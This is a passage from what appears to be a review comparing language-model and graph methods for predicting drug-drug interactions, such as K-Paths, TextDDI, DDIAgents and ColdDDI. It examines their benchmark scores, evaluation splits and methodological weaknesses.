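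The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On DrugBank, the 70B model with paths stayed 6 points ahead. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and it is unclear how the result carries over to newer models. A model that already knew more pharmacology might gain less from paths, as the 70B model did on severity and on the drug–disease questions, or it might use them better.

### More paths, unfiltered paths, and paths with definitions

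Abdullahi and colleagues chose the number of paths by testing the 8B model with 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 paths on validation data separate from the final test data. Gains shrank beyond 10 paths, which they attribute to redundancy or noise in the extra paths.

K-Paths also tested the shortest paths without the filter that keeps one path of each kind. F1 fell by about 7 points on DDInter and 4 on DrugBank. The filter helps, but most of the improvement remains without it. With unfiltered paths, F1 would still be about 40 on DDInter, compared with 12.7 with no context in the same test, and about 39 on DrugBank, compared with 0.6.

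Adding definitions to the paths did not help the 70B model, even though definitions and paths contain different facts. For example, ritonavir's definition identifies it as a CYP3A inhibitor, a role that a path with the word "binds" leaves out. The model's F1 went from 67.5 to 66.0 on PharmacotherapyDB, a difference well within the noise, and stayed at 46.2 on DDInter. The longer prompts also took more time and money to run, so Abdullahi and colleagues used paths alone.

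### Eighty-six answers that the prompt did not list

The rise on DrugBank, from almost nothing to above 40, is the most striking result in the table. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the prompt did not list the 86 interaction types and the program counted any reply it could not match to one of them as the most common type.

Suppose the program could match none of the replies. Every answer would then be the commonest type. The no-context scores suggest that this type makes up about 31% of the test questions, so accuracy would be about 31%. F1 for that type would be

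2 × 0.31 × 1 / (0.31 + 1) = 0.47

and zero for the other 85. Averaged over 86 types, macro F1 is about 0.6 on the 100-point scale. The 8B model's actual scores with no context were 31.4% and 0.65, with a kappa of 0.01. It did no better than a program that always gives the commonest answer.

These scores cannot show whether a model knows nothing about the interactions or describes them correctly but not in DrugBank's wording. For example, the reply "ritonavir may raise leflunomide to toxic levels" might be correct and still not match any DrugBank interaction type.

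Some types are also very close in meaning. One is an increase in a drug's metabolism, and another is a decrease in its concentration in the blood. Faster metabolism normally lowers the concentration, so a prescriber might respond to both in the same way, but only one counts as correct for each drug pair. Choosing the correct one requires knowledge of how DrugBank's editors word their entries as well as what the drugs do.

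Paths can supply that wording. Abdullahi and colleagues report that the test-time graph for DrugBank has 102 types of link, 23 of them from Hetionet, so the other 79 must be types of interaction. The retrieved paths contain 94 types of link, 15 of them from Hetionet, which again leaves 79. Every interaction type in the graph therefore appears in at least one retrieved path, though any single prompt would contain only a few of them.

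The wording is probably not the full explanation, however. Abdullahi and colleagues found in early trials that the model did better without the list of types than with it. In *Case-Based Reasoning Enhances the Predictive Power of LLMs in Drug-Drug Interaction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same two Llama models on DrugBank by having them choose from the set of types. With no other context, the 8B model had an accuracy of 8.7% and an F1 of 4.1, and the 70B model did hardly better. These models seem to be bad at picking the right type even when given the options. The 8.7% also suggests that most of the 31% in the K-Paths results comes from the default rule rather than from knowledge of the drugs.

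In the later paper *DDIAgents*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) train a conventional prediction model to shortlist the most likely interaction types, then give language models the question as multiple choice.

### Copying from similar drugs

Besides the wording, a path can come close to supplying the answer. Liu and colleagues give an example for rifabutin, an antibiotic, and zopiclone, a sleeping pill. Their method is different from K-Paths, but it also draws on Hetionet and known interactions, and one chain of facts in the prompt has a form that K-Paths could retrieve:

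- Rifabutin resembles rifapentine.
- Rifapentine can increase the metabolism of eszopiclone.
- Eszopiclone resembles zopiclone.

The correct answer is that rifabutin can increase the metabolism of zopiclone. A model can produce this answer by copying the middle sentence and changing both drug names, without any reasoning about enzymes.

Such copying may be reasonable. A pharmacist might make the same inference, because rifabutin and rifapentine are closely related drugs and eszopiclone is one of the two mirror-image molecules that make up zopiclone. But if paths help in this way, their value depends on whether the database already covers a similar pair, and a correct answer is weak evidence that the model can work out an interaction from a mechanism.

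The comparison with definitions is also less fair than it appears, because in the zero-shot tests the model with paths could read interactions from the training set and the model with definitions could not. The difference between their scores therefore reflects both the relations and the labelled examples. For mipomersen with oxymetholone, the graph evidence consisted of only two such examples, and neither involved oxymetholone.

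Testing prompts with only the biological links, and prompts with only labelled interactions, would help to separate the effects. Abdullahi and colleagues report neither test. Liu and colleagues come closest to the second with a baseline that gives the model ten labelled drug pairs, chosen because the drugs have similar molecular structures, and no paths. They also reran K-Paths for comparison. The table gives macro F1 on DrugBank. DeepSeek-V3 is a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters.

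| Model | Drugs in the pair that are unseen | No context | K-Paths | Ten labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | One | 4.1 | 9.1 | 42.4 |
| Llama 70B | One | 4.4 | 16.4 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One | 9.6 | 18.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.9 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama 70B | Both | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Both | 6.8 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

When one drug was unseen, ten labelled examples beat K-Paths by a wide margin for every model. The 8B model scored 42.4 with these examples, close to the 40.5 that Abdullahi and colleagues report for paths. Analogy with labelled pairs can therefore produce a gain of that size, but this does not show that it did so in the K-Paths experiment.

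When both drugs were unseen, the labelled pairs lost most of their value, presumably because the nearest examples no longer included either drug. K-Paths lost much less, and with the two larger models it was clearly more accurate (31% against 21% for Llama 70B, and 32% against 22% for DeepSeek-V3). Paths therefore seem to help when close examples are lacking, although macro F1 stays below 16.

The rerun's much lower scores also raise a question about the original result. Abdullahi and colleagues report a macro F1 of 40.5 for K-Paths with the 8B model, whereas Liu and colleagues got 9.1 with one unseen drug and 7.3 with two. Harder questions probably do not explain the gap, because EmerGNN, which learns directly from the graph without a language model, had an accuracy of 71% in the first study and 68% and 45% in the two settings of the second. The default rule cannot explain it either, because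 it affects only one of the 86 types and so hardly changes macro F1.

Three explanations remain. Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and may not have reproduced K-Paths faithfully. The form of the question also differed, and having to choose from a list of types may have lowered the model's score. Finally, there is the doubt about the link counts in the test-time graph. If the original search could use the answers to other test questions, the original score would be too high. Neither study shows which explanation is right, so the figure of 40.5 deserves less confidence than the results on the other two collections.

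Scrambling the paths is another useful control. *HypoKG* (2026) does this for a different task, in which models use paths to propose biomedical hypotheses. It keeps the two ends of each path and shuffles the items in between, which breaks the chain of causes but leaves the question the same. Four stronger models then scored much lower on how well their claims fitted the evidence. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, showed almost no change in one of the two conditions, so it was apparently not using the middle of the path. Some models clearly use the items in the middle of a path, but one can't assume that any particular model does. Abdullahi and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the Llama models.

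### After fine-tuning, definitions catch up

Abdullahi and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8B model on the training questions, once with definitions in the prompt and once with paths. They used QLoRA, which saves memory by keeping the original model fixed in compressed form and training only a small set of added weights. The next table gives macro F1, with accuracy in brackets, and includes EmerGNN, which was trained on the complete graph.

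| Test | Llama 8B with definitions | Llama 8B with paths | EmerGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDInter | 68.0 (82.4%) | 68.6 (80.6%) | 68.0 (84.3%) |
| PharmacotherapyDB | 79.9 (81.7%) | 76.7 (78.6%) | 68.4 (71.4%) |
| DrugBank | 68.2 (73.2%) | 65.6 (71.8%) | 59.4 (71.0%) |

After training, paths no longer had an advantage over definitions. On DrugBank, paths led by 40 points before training but trailed by 2.6 afterward. On DDInter, the two were about equal, with definitions ahead on accuracy and paths ahead on F1 and kappa. The difference on PharmacotherapyDB is only eight questions and may be due to chance.

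Training also affected scores more than the choice of evidence did. On DDInter, the 8B model scored 46.8 with paths and no training, and 68.0 with definitions and training.

Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that definitions give a more direct signal that is rich in meaning and easier to learn from. Definitions also contain facts that the graph's links leave out, such as whether a drug inhibits an enzyme. An untrained model may be unable to use "CYP3A inhibitor" to predict a severity grade. After training on thousands of labelled examples, it could learn which combinations of descriptions tend to go with which grade.

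Another explanation for the paths' earlier lead is less favorable to them but compatible with the first. Fine-tuning teaches the model which answers exist, how DrugBank words them and how common each one is. If paths had helped the untrained model partly by supplying this information, their advantage should shrink after training. It shrank by far the most on DrugBank, where the untrained model lacked the list of answers.

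The small differences in the table are uncertain because of how Abdullahi and colleagues limited input length during training. They set the maximum to the average length for each collection. Taken literally, this would have cut off the end of every longer-than-average prompt, including part of the evidence for some questions. It isn't clear which kind of evidence would have lost more text.

K-Paths needs no training, but it does need known drug interactions to add to its graph. A team that can build the graph usually also has the labels to fine-tune a model, because they are the same data. Using paths instead of fine-tuning saves computing. Fine-tuning typically took up to a day on eight high-end graphics processors, whereas K-Paths retrieved the evidence for all the DDInter test questions in 18 minutes.

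The choice of evidence matters even less when all the drugs in the DrugBank test also appear in the training data. The fine-tuned model then had an accuracy of 93.5% with definitions and 93.6% with paths, though definitions were ahead on F1 (91.7 against 89.0). Accuracy fell to 73% and 72% with unseen drugs, which shows how much a method can gain from training on the drugs it is tested on.

### The paths kept most of what a graph method needs

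A separate experiment avoids the problem of wording by using graph neural networks, which learn from the links themselves and always output one of the allowed answers. Abdullahi and colleagues trained two of them, EmerGNN and the simpler RGCN, first on the complete graph and then on only the links that K-Paths had retrieved. Keeping only the retrieved links removed about 94% of the links for DDInter and about 90% for DrugBank.

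EmerGNN scored almost the same with the smaller graph:

| Test | EmerGNN, complete graph | EmerGNN, retrieved links | RGCN, complete graph | RGCN, retrieved links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDInter | 68.0 | 68.9 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| PharmacotherapyDB | 68.4 | 68.1 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| DrugBank | 59.4 | 59.1 | 15.5 | 17.5 |

Each pass through the DDInter training data took EmerGNN 102 seconds instead of 606. Short, varied paths seem to keep nearly all the information that these methods can use, which is good evidence for the retrieval step. However, the retrieved links still include the known interactions, so the result does not show whether the methods rely on biology or on analogy with those interactions. EmerGNN also uses the drugs' molecular structures, which would reduce any loss from a smaller graph.

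### Pairs that the graph does not cover, and drugs that do not interact

The model gets no path between the drugs in about 29% of the DDInter questions and 13% of the DrugBank ones. Abdullahi and colleagues include these questions in the average scores and do not report separate scores for them. If the 8B model's 7-point gain in accuracy on DDInter came entirely from questions with a path, the gain on those questions would be about 10 points. The actual difference between the two groups could be larger, since partial evidence can also make an answer worse.

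Abdullahi and colleagues describe mixed results for questions where the graph has no information on either drug. The model was sometimes right from its training alone, and definitions occasionally helped. They call this a natural ceiling for any method that depends on retrieval. A practical system could use definitions when it finds no path. For mipomersen with oxymetholone, using definitions would have produced the correct answer, "major", where the partial graph evidence led to "moderate". One example is not enough to recommend this policy, but it would be easy to test.

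Neither drug-pair test allows the answer "no interaction", so the scores don't measure how often a model given paths would wrongly report an interaction between two drugs that are safe together. Paths might well make this error more common, because many harmless pairs share an enzyme or a side effect, and a prompt with ten sentences about what two drugs have in common could lead a model to report a problem.

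Abdullahi and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. K-Paths relies on types of interaction already on record, so it may miss kinds that nobody has described. Sparse or biased coverage in the graph could also hurt its answers. The second limit probably affects new drugs most, because they have had the least time to accumulate links.

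## A retest on newly approved drugs

In 2026 Shen and colleagues tested K-Paths on newly approved drugs, comparing it with their own system, DDIAgents. They divided drugs by approval date, so that every method could learn only from older drugs before being tested on newer ones. K-Paths scored higher than a plain language model when one drug in a pair was new, but barely higher when both were. TextDDI and DDI-GPT, two language-model methods trained on labelled interactions, scored higher than K-Paths in both settings. However, some of the comparison is unsound, including the plain model's scores on DrugBank.

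### Why the approval date matters

Researchers usually pick the unseen drugs at random. But companies often release several similar drugs within a few years, so many of the drugs picked this way have close relatives in the training data. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking drug–drug interaction prediction methods*, mapped DrugBank's drugs by chemical structure and found that drugs from the same period tend to cluster. They attribute this to technical breakthroughs, safety problems with older drugs and new epidemics.

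To see how much this matters, they built a stricter split. They linked every pair of drugs whose similarity exceeded a threshold, then assigned each cluster of linked drugs entirely to either the known or the new side. This ensured that no new drug's similarity to a known drug exceeded the threshold. This split agreed best with real approval dates among the eight splitting methods they compared.

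Almost all of the ten methods did worse on the stricter split. EmerGNN, the graph network from the K-Paths experiments, did best on random splits, but TextDDI and DDI-GPT beat it on the stricter one. In the most extreme case among nine interaction types, EmerGNN's score fell from 96.7 to 24.1, while DDI-GPT's fell from 92.4 to 72.4.

Published scores can therefore greatly overstate performance on new drugs. *Computational approaches for drug–drug interaction prediction*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that graph methods routinely exceed an AUC of 0.95 on curated tests. Shen and colleagues split drugs by approval date and measured AUC on TWOSIDES, a database of side effects linked to pairs of drugs. The best method reached 0.87 when one drug in the pair was new and 0.66 when both were.

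### Scores on DrugBank

For the DrugBank test, Shen and colleagues used 1,020 older drugs and 129 newer ones. The methods could learn from 83,272 interactions among the older drugs. Shen and colleagues then tested how well each method identified which of 86 interaction types applied to 20,031 pairs with one newer drug and 1,298 pairs with two. The table gives macro F1, with accuracy in brackets. TIGER is a graph method that also uses molecular structure, and CBR-DDI, from Liu and colleagues, gives a model similar past cases.

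| Method | One new drug | Two new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 4.1 (8.7%) | 3.9 (7.3%) |
| EmerGNN | 13.3 (29.6%) | 3.5 (15.3%) |
| K-Paths | 21.4 (35.3%) | 3.7 (19.5%) |
| TIGER | 26.8 (46.0%) | 3.3 (20.6%) |
| CBR-DDI | 31.5 (41.4%) | 4.5 (23.4%) |
| TextDDI | 31.7 (49.5%) | 8.3 (28.8%) |
| DDI-GPT | 34.7 (50.7%) | 15.0 (33.5%) |
| DDIAgents | 45.5 (55.8%) | 18.2 (38.2%) |

When both drugs were new, K-Paths was right on about one pair in five, but its F1 of 3.7 is roughly what a method would get by classifying three of the 86 types perfectly and failing on all the others. Its correct answers were probably mostly on a few common types. F1 is also noisy because the 1,298 pairs average only 15 per type.

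The plain model's row probably does not come from this test. Shen and colleagues describe the model as Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, but all four of its scores match, to two decimal places, those that Liu and colleagues published in 2025 for a different model, Llama 8B, on a different split of the drugs. For pairs of older drugs, the plain model's accuracy and F1 match the earlier paper's scores for Llama 70B. The two papers share an author, and the numbers were most likely carried over from one to the other. If so, we can't tell from comparing 3.7 with 3.9 whether paths help with two new drugs.

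It is also unclear how Shen and colleagues ran K-Paths. In their test, it was 92.5% accurate on pairs of older drugs. On such pairs, Liu and colleagues got only 23.8% with paths and Llama 70B without fine-tuning, while Abdullahi and colleagues got 93.6% after fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues therefore probably either fine-tuned the model or gave it a shortlist of likely answers. The results with one new drug also suggest this. Seven other trained or assisted methods appear in both papers, and all were less accurate on the approval-date split, whereas K-Paths was slightly more accurate than in any of Liu and colleagues' runs.

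K-Paths' 17-point lead over the plain model therefore doesn't measure what paths add to a prompt. But if Shen and colleagues did fine-tune K-Paths, the comparison with TextDDI, which K-Paths lost by 10 points, is fairer than it looks.

### How TextDDI reads descriptions

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced TextDDI in *Learning to Describe for Predicting Zero-shot Drug-Drug Interactions*. "Zero-shot" in the title means that the drugs are new, not that the model had no training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to choose among the 86 types based on a few sentences about each drug. They took these sentences from DrugBank's sections on background, uses and mechanism of action, and left out the section on interactions, which could contain the answer.

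The text about two drugs often runs to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), but the prompt holds only 256. A second model therefore picks the sentences one at a time. Nobody has labelled which sentences are useful, so this selector learns by trial and error. After each choice, the program calculates how far the correct answer is ahead of its closest rival:

d = log P(correct type) − log P(most likely wrong type)

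The selector earns a reward when its sentence raises d, with different weights for right and wrong predictions.

One example involves aclidinium, an inhaled drug for chronic lung disease, and butylscopolamine, which treats abdominal cramps. Both block the nerve signal acetylcholine. With randomly chosen sentences, including one about aclidinium's approval date, the model wrongly predicted a weaker airway-opening effect. When the selector chose sentences about acetylcholine receptors, the model correctly predicted a stronger anticholinergic (acetylcholine-blocking) effect.

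Zhu and colleagues also split drugs by date, and they tested how much each kind of input contributes:

| What the model reads | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Drug ID numbers | 21.1 |
| Drug names | 42.1 |
| Names and truncated descriptions | 48.0 |
| Names and random sentences | 48.8 |
| Names and selected sentences | 52.5 |

With names alone, TextDDI still beat the best graph method, which scored 32.9. Names often indicate a drug's class, as the ending "-statin" does, and RoBERTa's original training data may also have included text about some of the drugs. TextDDI's advantage over graph methods therefore comes largely from names, which the model in K-Paths also receives. Descriptions add another 6 to 10 points.

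Graph facts can help a model more than text does. When Liang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model, it ranked drug pairs better with graph facts than with text descriptions, and best with both. But the descriptions omitted the names of specific enzymes and targets, and so contained less information than a DrugBank entry.

Liu, Tao and Ren (2026), in *Enhanced Drug-drug Interaction Prediction Using Adaptive Knowledge Integration*, test another text-based method, which adds a label for each drug's chemical group to its description or structure. They divide interactions, rather than drugs, between training and test data. The same drug can therefore appear in both, so their results provide little evidence about new drugs.

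### DDI-GPT also uses a graph

DDI-GPT, the strongest of the language-model methods, combines a knowledge graph with a pretrained language model. According to the project's software page, for each pair of drugs it builds an input sentence from related items in the graph, and a trained model makes the prediction. Shen and colleagues attribute the limited scores of language-model methods to their reliance on text alone, which is wrong for DDI-GPT.

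Xu, Xu and Bulusu (2026) describe the technique in more detail under the name BEACON, which appears to be a later version of DDI-GPT with the same headline scores. BEACON turns items in the graph into words and the links between them into grammatical relations. It restricts which words the model can relate to each other to match the links in the graph. To explain a prediction, it changes the input and identifies the genes, enzymes and pathways that drive the result.

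DDI-GPT's lead over K-Paths therefore doesn't show that text works better than graphs, because training or the choice of graph facts could explain it. DDI-GPT uses the items directly linked to each drug, which exist even when no short path joins the two drugs. That might matter most when both drugs are new, the case in which DDI-GPT's F1 was four times that of K-Paths.

### How CBR-DDI uses past cases

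CBR stands for case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. Liu and colleagues build a library of known interactions, each with descriptions of the drugs, paths between them, the interaction type and an explanation. For a new pair, the program scores each case by

similarity = λ × (similarity of descriptions) + (1 − λ) × (similarity of graph connections)

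where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The prompt includes the five most similar cases and five paths between the new drugs. K-Paths takes the shortest paths, but here a version of EmerGNN trained on known interactions selects the ones it gives most weight. It also reduces the 86 types to a shortlist of three, each with a probability.

Most of CBR-DDI's accuracy seems to come from the shortlist. On Liu and colleagues' own split with one new drug, CBR-DDI with Llama 70B had an accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 68.3% without the past cases, 69.4% without the paths, and 68.1% for EmerGNN alone. The version of EmerGNN inside CBR-DDI also uses drug descriptions and may be somewhat more accurate, in which case the language model would add even less.

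The explanations in the library are also weak evidence of mechanism, because a language model writes them after it has seen the correct answer. For example, the paths between loratadine, an allergy drug, and nifedipine, which lowers blood pressure, go from loratadine to a similar drug, then to a drug similar to that one, and then through genes that the last drug affects. The model uses these paths to explain a skin condition, high pressure in the liver's main vein and pus in the urine. The explanation describes these links as "educated guesses".

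The methods in the DrugBank table thus had very different kinds of help:

| Method | Trained on known interactions | Shortlist of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | No | No |
| K-Paths | Unclear | Unclear |
| TextDDI | Yes | No |
| DDI-GPT | Yes | No |
| CBR-DDI | Only the graph network | Yes, three types |
| DDIAgents | Only the model that makes the shortlist | Yes, five types |

### Ranking side effects in TWOSIDES

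A pair of drugs in TWOSIDES can have several of 209 side effects, so Shen and colleagues score each method on the five it ranks as most likely. Hit@5 is the share of pairs for which at least one of the five is on record. NDCG@5 also accounts for how many are correct and how high they rank. A correct answer in position i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, and the total is divided by the highest possible total for that pair.

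Suppose a pair has six recorded side effects, and a method's second and fifth answers are correct. The method earns 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02 points. Five correct answers would have earned 2.95, so its NDCG@5 is about 0.35, while Hit@5 counts the pair as a full success.

The next table gives both scores on a scale of 0 to 100. MLP is a simple neural network that sees only molecular structure.

| Method | One new drug: Hit@5 | One new drug: NDCG@5 | Two new drugs: Hit@5 | Two new drugs: NDCG@5 |
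|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 27.3 | 7.9 | 23.8 | 6.6 |
| K-Paths | 31.2 | 9.6 | 24.0 | 5.8 |
| MLP | 40.1 | 14.3 | 26.8 | 7.2 |
| CBR-DDI | 35.1 | 13.1 | 32.8 | 10.3 |
| TextDDI | 42.0 | 15.4 | 29.4 | 9.8 |
| DDI-GPT | 43.9 | 17.3 | 33.5 | 10.2 |
| DDIAgents | 53.9 | 21.2 | 42.3 | 14.1 |

The plain model's scores here do not match those in the earlier paper, which used a different measure, so this is probably the better test of what K-Paths adds. K-Paths raises Hit@5 by about 4 points when one drug in the pair is new. When both are new, the difference is less than one of the 194 test pairs, and NDCG@5 is slightly lower with K-Paths. MLP, which uses neither a graph nor a language model, beat K-Paths on all four measures.

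This is the pattern one would expect if paths help mainly by pointing to recorded interactions of similar drugs. A new drug often has no close relative among the older ones, and when both drugs are new, each must resemble an older drug for the analogy to work. Liu and colleagues did find that paths helped when both drugs were unseen, but on a split that did not follow approval dates.

### How DDIAgents divides the evidence

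DDIAgents starts from the observation that different interactions call for different evidence. Esomeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, blocks the enzyme that activates clopidogrel, so a graph of drugs and enzymes is useful. Sildenafil can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure when taken with erythrityl tetranitrate, which can be recognized as a risk from the nitrate group in its molecular structure. For other pairs, the instructions for taking a drug may matter most.

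The system has several "experts", which are copies of one language model with different instructions. It works in rounds:

1. A planner sets up three experts. In the first round they are a pharmacist, a pharmacokineticist and a pharmacologist.
2. The planner chooses which sources each expert receives. These include molecular structures, shared targets, shared side effects and six classes of known interactions, such as those that affect metabolism.
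3. A search program finds the entries in those sources that are most similar to the question.
4. Each expert chooses an answer from the shortlist and explains it.
5. A further copy of the model either gives a final answer or requests another round with new experts, up to a maximum of three rounds.

One test pair was pirfenidone, which treats lung scarring, and teriflunomide, the active product of leflunomide. With GPT-4o, the first three experts disagreed. The system then added specialists in toxicology, drug regulation and liver injury, and reached the correct answer, a higher risk of adverse effects. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it stopped after one round and gave a wrong answer. The pharmacologist chose "increased serum concentration" but argued for "decreased metabolism", and the final answer had the same mismatch.

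Shen and colleagues then gave every expert all the sources. On DrugBank pairs with one new drug, F1 fell from 45.5 to 40.2 and accuracy from 55.8% to 52.2%. F1 fell less when they kept the same three experts throughout (to 44.4) or stopped after one round (to 42.2). Extra evidence can evidently make answers worse, at least for a small model. Liu and colleagues saw a similar decline in accuracy as they added paths to CBR-DDI, though it rose at first.

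The test does not show that the planner judges relevance well. Giving each expert a random selection of sources would also shorten the prompts and make the experts' views more varied, and Shen and colleagues do not report trying this. The experts also drew heavily on known metabolic and synergistic interactions, so analogy with labelled examples may again matter.

Much of DDIAgents' score also comes from the shortlist. The model that produces the shortlist has exactly the same scores as DDI-GPT and is probably DDI-GPT. Its five candidates include the correct type for 93.9% of pairs with one new drug, so a random pick would be right about 19% of the time, more than twice as often as the plain model. Always taking the top candidate gives 50.7%. DDIAgents raises this to 55.8%, a modest gain, and its gain in F1 is larger.

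Using language models to choose from the shortlist does not always improve the results. Reflexion, in which a single agent criticizes and revises its own answers, had an accuracy of 47.3%, below that of the top candidate. MDAgents, a multi-agent system for medical decisions, came close to DDIAgents in accuracy (54.7%) but not in F1 (39.5).

### Who judged the explanations

Shen and colleagues also used GPT-4o, with no clinicians, to compare the explanations from DDIAgents and MDAgents. GPT-4o chose those from DDIAgents in 69% of DrugBank comparisons and 71% of TWOSIDES comparisons. The criteria were thoroughness, diversity of mechanisms, rationality and overall usefulness, with no separate score for factual accuracy.

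In one of the paper's examples, DDIAgents correctly predicted that riociguat and macitentan, two drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs, can together lower blood pressure too far. But its explanation would mislead a pharmacist who relied on it to understand how the drugs work. Several of its experts said macitentan blocks VEGF receptors, which are involved in blood vessel growth. It blocks endothelin receptors, as one expert correctly stated. The experts also said riociguat blocks the enzyme that breaks down the signalling molecule cGMP, when it stimulates the enzyme that makes cGMP.

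### Larger and newer models

Replacing Qwen 2.5 7B with GPT-4o, a much more capable model, hardly changed DDIAgents' accuracy on DrugBank pairs in which both drugs are new (38.2% to 38.3%), though F1 rose from 18.2 to 20.8. The shortlist contains the right answer for 89.5% of these pairs, so it is not the main obstacle. GPT-4o dates from 2024, as does DeepSeek-V3, the newest model that Liu and colleagues used. The training data of models from 2026 may already cover many of these "new" drugs, so a fair test of those models would need drugs approved after their training data ends.

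## Whether models use the shared enzyme or target they are shown

K-Paths, CBR-DDI and DDIAgents all give a language model evidence, but their scores do not show whether the model used it.

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) describes an early case outside medicine. Researchers trained question-answering models with a knowledge graph, then altered every link in the graph before testing the models. Accuracy stayed high, and one model answered commonsense questions more accurately with a corrupted graph than with the original.

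Liang and colleagues built ColdDDI, a test suite of 1,900 drugs, to look for the same problem in drug interactions. The task is to predict whether two drugs interact, and a random fifth of the drugs are left out of fine-tuning. The main language model, a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, is fine-tuned on pairs of the remaining drugs. Its prompt names the two drugs and lists up to three items of each kind for each drug, such as targets, enzymes and transporters. The lists are separate, so the model must compare them to find a shared enzyme. The prompt includes no known interactions.

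To reduce computation, most of the language-model experiments average three runs, each on a different random subset of 800 drugs. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from these subsets and cover pairs in which both drugs are unseen.

### Which interactions have a recorded mediator

A program first uses keywords in DrugBank's description to classify each interaction as pharmacokinetic (PK) or pharmacodynamic (PD). It then searches for a mediator with compatible roles, which must be a shared enzyme or transporter for a PK interaction, or a shared target (the protein through which a drug has its effect) for a PD interaction.

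Lumacaftor and daptomycin are a PK pair with a mediator, because lumacaftor inhibits ABCB1, a transporter that carries daptomycin. Bivalirudin and dabigatran, two drugs that prevent clots, are a PD pair with a mediator, because both inhibit the same clotting protein.

Aspirin and warfarin have no recorded mediator, although their interaction, which raises the risk of bleeding, is among the best known in medicine. Aspirin stops platelets from clumping, and warfarin lowers the supply of active vitamin K that several clotting factors need. The two mechanisms share only their outcome, bleeding. A missing mediator therefore does not mean an interaction is rare or poorly understood.

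CYP3A4 is the mediator in 48% of the pharmacokinetic interactions that have one, and the five most common enzymes and transporters account for 81%.

Two annotators with graduate training in pharmacology checked 500 of the labels, and a third expert settled disagreements. They accepted 27 of the 29 PD mediators but only 102 of the 131 PK ones. The program counts any enzyme with compatible roles, but the annotators accepted only a clear cause of the interaction. So in roughly a fifth of the PK cases, a model could use the labeled mediator to reach the right answer without finding the real mechanism.

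The annotators also agreed with every "no mediator" label, but this is weaker support than it looks, because their task was to judge whether the mediator the program found was valid, and for these pairs it had found none.

### The fine-tuned model misses mostly interactions without a mediator

The fine-tuned 1B model found about nine in ten interactions that had a recorded mediator, and far fewer of the others:

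| Group | Share of all interactions | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PK, mediator recorded | 29.6% | 89% | 0.88 |
| PD, mediator recorded | 3.8% | 93% | 0.93 |
| PK, no mediator recorded | 22.6% | 40% | 0.60 |
| PD, no mediator recorded | 43.9% | 62% | 0.75 |

The two groups without a mediator make up 66.5% of all interactions, so the high recall figures apply to only a third of them. Weighting each group's recall by its share gives the overall figure:

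0.296 × 89 + 0.038 × 93 + 0.226 × 40 + 0.439 × 62 ≈ 66%

This is close to the 65.2% that Liang and colleagues measured on all 1,900 drugs. Recall was a little higher on the subsets, at 69.7%, partly because the subsets contain more PK interactions with a mediator. By the same weighting, about nine in ten of the interactions the model missed had no recorded mediator.

Recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. The published precision and recall imply that the model also answered "yes" for about 28% of pairs with no recorded interaction. It answered "yes" only slightly more often, 40% of the time, for PK interactions without a mediator. An AUC of 0.60 also suggests that the model only weakly distinguishes interacting pairs from those with no recorded interaction.

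On all 1,900 drugs, 72% of the pairs the model flagged were recorded interactions. If the model ran on every pair of unseen drugs instead of the test's even mix, that share would fall to roughly 54%.

Still, the 1B model did better than the conventional methods when both drugs were unseen. This table gives AUC on all 1,900 drugs. MKG-FENN, like TIGER, combines a knowledge graph with molecular structure, and DeepDDI compares drug structures.

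| Method | Both drugs seen | One unseen | Both unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKG-FENN | 0.999 | 0.703 | 0.563 |
| DeepDDI | 0.997 | 0.819 | 0.672 |
| TextDDI | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.658 |
| EmerGNN | 0.980 | 0.799 | 0.707 |
| TIGER | 0.976 | 0.771 | 0.630 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 1B | 0.916 | 0.806 | 0.764 |

The methods that rank first and last of these six on seen drugs switch places on unseen ones. MKG-FENN's recall was 100% when both drugs were unseen, but this is misleading because it answered "yes" for 99.96% of the pairs.

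### A gap in recall does not prove that the model read the enzyme

The difference in recall suggests that the model relies on mediators, but interactions with a mediator might be easier to predict for some other reason. Liang and colleagues compare methods by averaging recall across the PK and PD groups, then subtracting recall without a mediator from recall with one. The gap is 40 points for the fine-tuned model and 39 for EmerGNN, the graph method from the earlier comparisons.

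HDN-DDI and SSI-DDI, two methods that receive only molecular structures and no enzyme or target data, also have gaps of 21 and 18 points. Some of the advantage must therefore come from other properties of these drug pairs. For example, drugs that act on the same protein may have similar structures or belong to classes with many known interactions.

Structural similarity between the two drugs does not explain the whole gap. Among the PK pairs with the least similar structures, the 1B model found 84% of interactions with a mediator and 31% of those without. Among the most similar pairs, it found 91% and 51%.

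The model could also have learned that well-documented drugs tend to interact. Liang and colleagues partly rule this out by restricting the comparison pairs, which have no recorded interaction, to drugs with at least two relevant entries each. With this restriction, the difference in AUC between interactions with and without a mediator rose from 0.25 to 0.30, under a simpler rule that ignores the drugs' roles.

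A more demanding comparison would use only pairs that share an enzyme but have no recorded interaction, and Liang and colleagues do not report one. This comparison matters because the prompt's template, like a K-Paths sentence, names enzymes without giving the drugs' roles. If the model answers "yes" whenever both lists contain CYP3A4, it is using the evidence, but it would wrongly flag many harmless pairs.

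### Masking drug names and enzymes

Liang and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the drug names, the names of items from the graph, or both with placeholders in the fine-tuned model's input. They did not retrain the model, so any change comes from the missing names. The table gives AUC.

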